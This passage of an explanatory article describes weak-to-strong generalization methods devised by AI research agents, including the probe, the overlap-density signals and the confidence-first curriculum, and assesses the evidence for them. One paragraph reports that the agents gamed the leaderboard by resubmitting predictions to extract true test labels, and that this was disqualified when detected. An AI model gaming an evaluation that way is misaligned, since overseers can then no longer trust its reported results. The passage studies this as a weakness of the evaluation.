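| EM posterior | 0.78 | Probability from Bayes' rule | Corrected labels, two rounds of retraining |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | Sum of four signals | Equal numbers from each class |
| Confidence-first curriculum | 0.68 | Supervisor's confidence | Second phase on all labels |
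| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Drop in the student's loss | Cross-fitted labels, both reply orders |

The probe in the first method looks for a direction in the strong model's activations along which the preferred reply stays the same when the two replies swap places. This requires no labels, but it doesn't determine which end of the direction means "better", so the agents chose the end that agreed with most of the weak labels. Labels that matched the probe's output then appeared more often in the training data.

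After one pass through this data, the agents made small random changes to the student's parameters and moved towards the changes that made its predictions more confident and more consistent between the two orders. For a student that gives reply A a probability of p in one order and q in the other, the reward was:

reward = (1 − |p − q|) × |2p − 1|

If p and q are both 0.95, the reward is 0.90. If the student picks whichever reply comes first, p might be 0.95 and q 0.05, and the reward falls to 0.09. This step can therefore remove a bias towards one position, but it can't remove a preference for length, because a student that always picks the longer reply is consistent and gets a high reward.

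### Why overlap density favours middling confidence

The idea of overlap comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024). Some examples contain an easy pattern that the supervisor can recognize, some contain a hard pattern that only the student can learn, and some contain both, which is the overlap. Suppose a supervisor recognizes the word "excellent" in a book review but not the praise in "I missed my stop because of it". If a review contains both, the supervisor labels it correctly because of "excellent", and the student can learn from that label what the harder phrase means. The student can then judge reviews that contain only the harder phrase.

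The agents' version adds up four standardized signals for each label:

- how well a cross-fitted classifier predicts the label from the strong model's representation
- the share of neighbouring examples with the same label
- how close those neighbours are
- how close the supervisor's entropy is to half its maximum

It then keeps the highest-scoring half of the labels. The last signal is:

signal = −(H − 0.35)² / (2 × width²)

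Here H is the entropy of the supervisor's probabilities, and the width sets how quickly the signal falls. The signal is highest when the supervisor's confidence is about 0.89. It is lower at 0.75, lower still at 0.99, and lowest of the four at 0.55.

The reasoning is that a supervisor is nearly certain about examples that contain only the easy pattern, and the student learns little from these beyond a shortcut. When the supervisor is close to guessing, the label is mostly noise. Moderate confidence may indicate that an example contains both the easy and the hard pattern, but it is only a rough guide, because a borderline example of the easy pattern could produce the same confidence.

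This signal measures how useful a label might be, so it can help the student even if it fails a direct test of reliability. If the supervisor is calibrated, labels with a confidence of 0.99 are right more often than those with 0.89, but this signal ranks the 0.99 labels lower.

The confidence-first curriculum trains the student for two epochs on the half of the labels with the highest supervisor confidence, then for three epochs on all of them at half the learning rate. The student first learns from the cleaner labels but still sees the hard examples that a filter would discard. The curriculum's PGR of 0.68 is at least 0.45 above that of training on confident labels alone, although both methods use the same score. Much of the difference must come from how they use it, or from how long people and agents spent tuning them.

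### How much the agents' results show

None of the five results isolates the effect of a reliability score. Wen and colleagues write that the agents usually tested the components of their methods separately, but the published PGRs are for complete methods. Two of overlap density's signals closely resemble filters that made students worse in EleutherAI's experiments. The different outcomes may be due to the other two signals, the models, the task or the tuning. EleutherAI also tried three modified loss functions, including one that mixes the weak labels with the student's own predictions, and none was convincingly better than ordinary training.

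The agents could also submit predictions for the test set as often as they liked. If PGR has a standard error of 0.05, the best of 100 equally good attempts will score about 0.13 too high on average. An error that large could change the ranking of the five methods but could not by itself explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.93.

Unlimited submissions also let agents extract true labels by changing one prediction, resubmitting and checking whether PGR rose. With 1,000 test examples and a 20-point gap between the supervisor and the student trained on true labels, correcting one answer raises PGR by 0.005. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers disqualified the cheating they detected. Wen and colleagues found that submission limits stopped such tricks only when they were very low, such as ten over hundreds of hours of work.

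Tests on other tasks are better evidence. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to judging mathematics and code solutions, changing only their settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

In the production test with Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was 0.5 percentage points, which is within the noise. Anthropic and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both say this test used the agents' best method. According to Wen and colleagues, it used EM posterior, which was not the best, so the test does not show how the best method would have performed.

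The method that failed on code relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much weaker for code than for mathematics. Weak initial predictions also limited how well EM posterior worked in production. Before choosing a method that relies on these predictions, a developer should therefore test the strong model, before training it, on a few examples with true labels.
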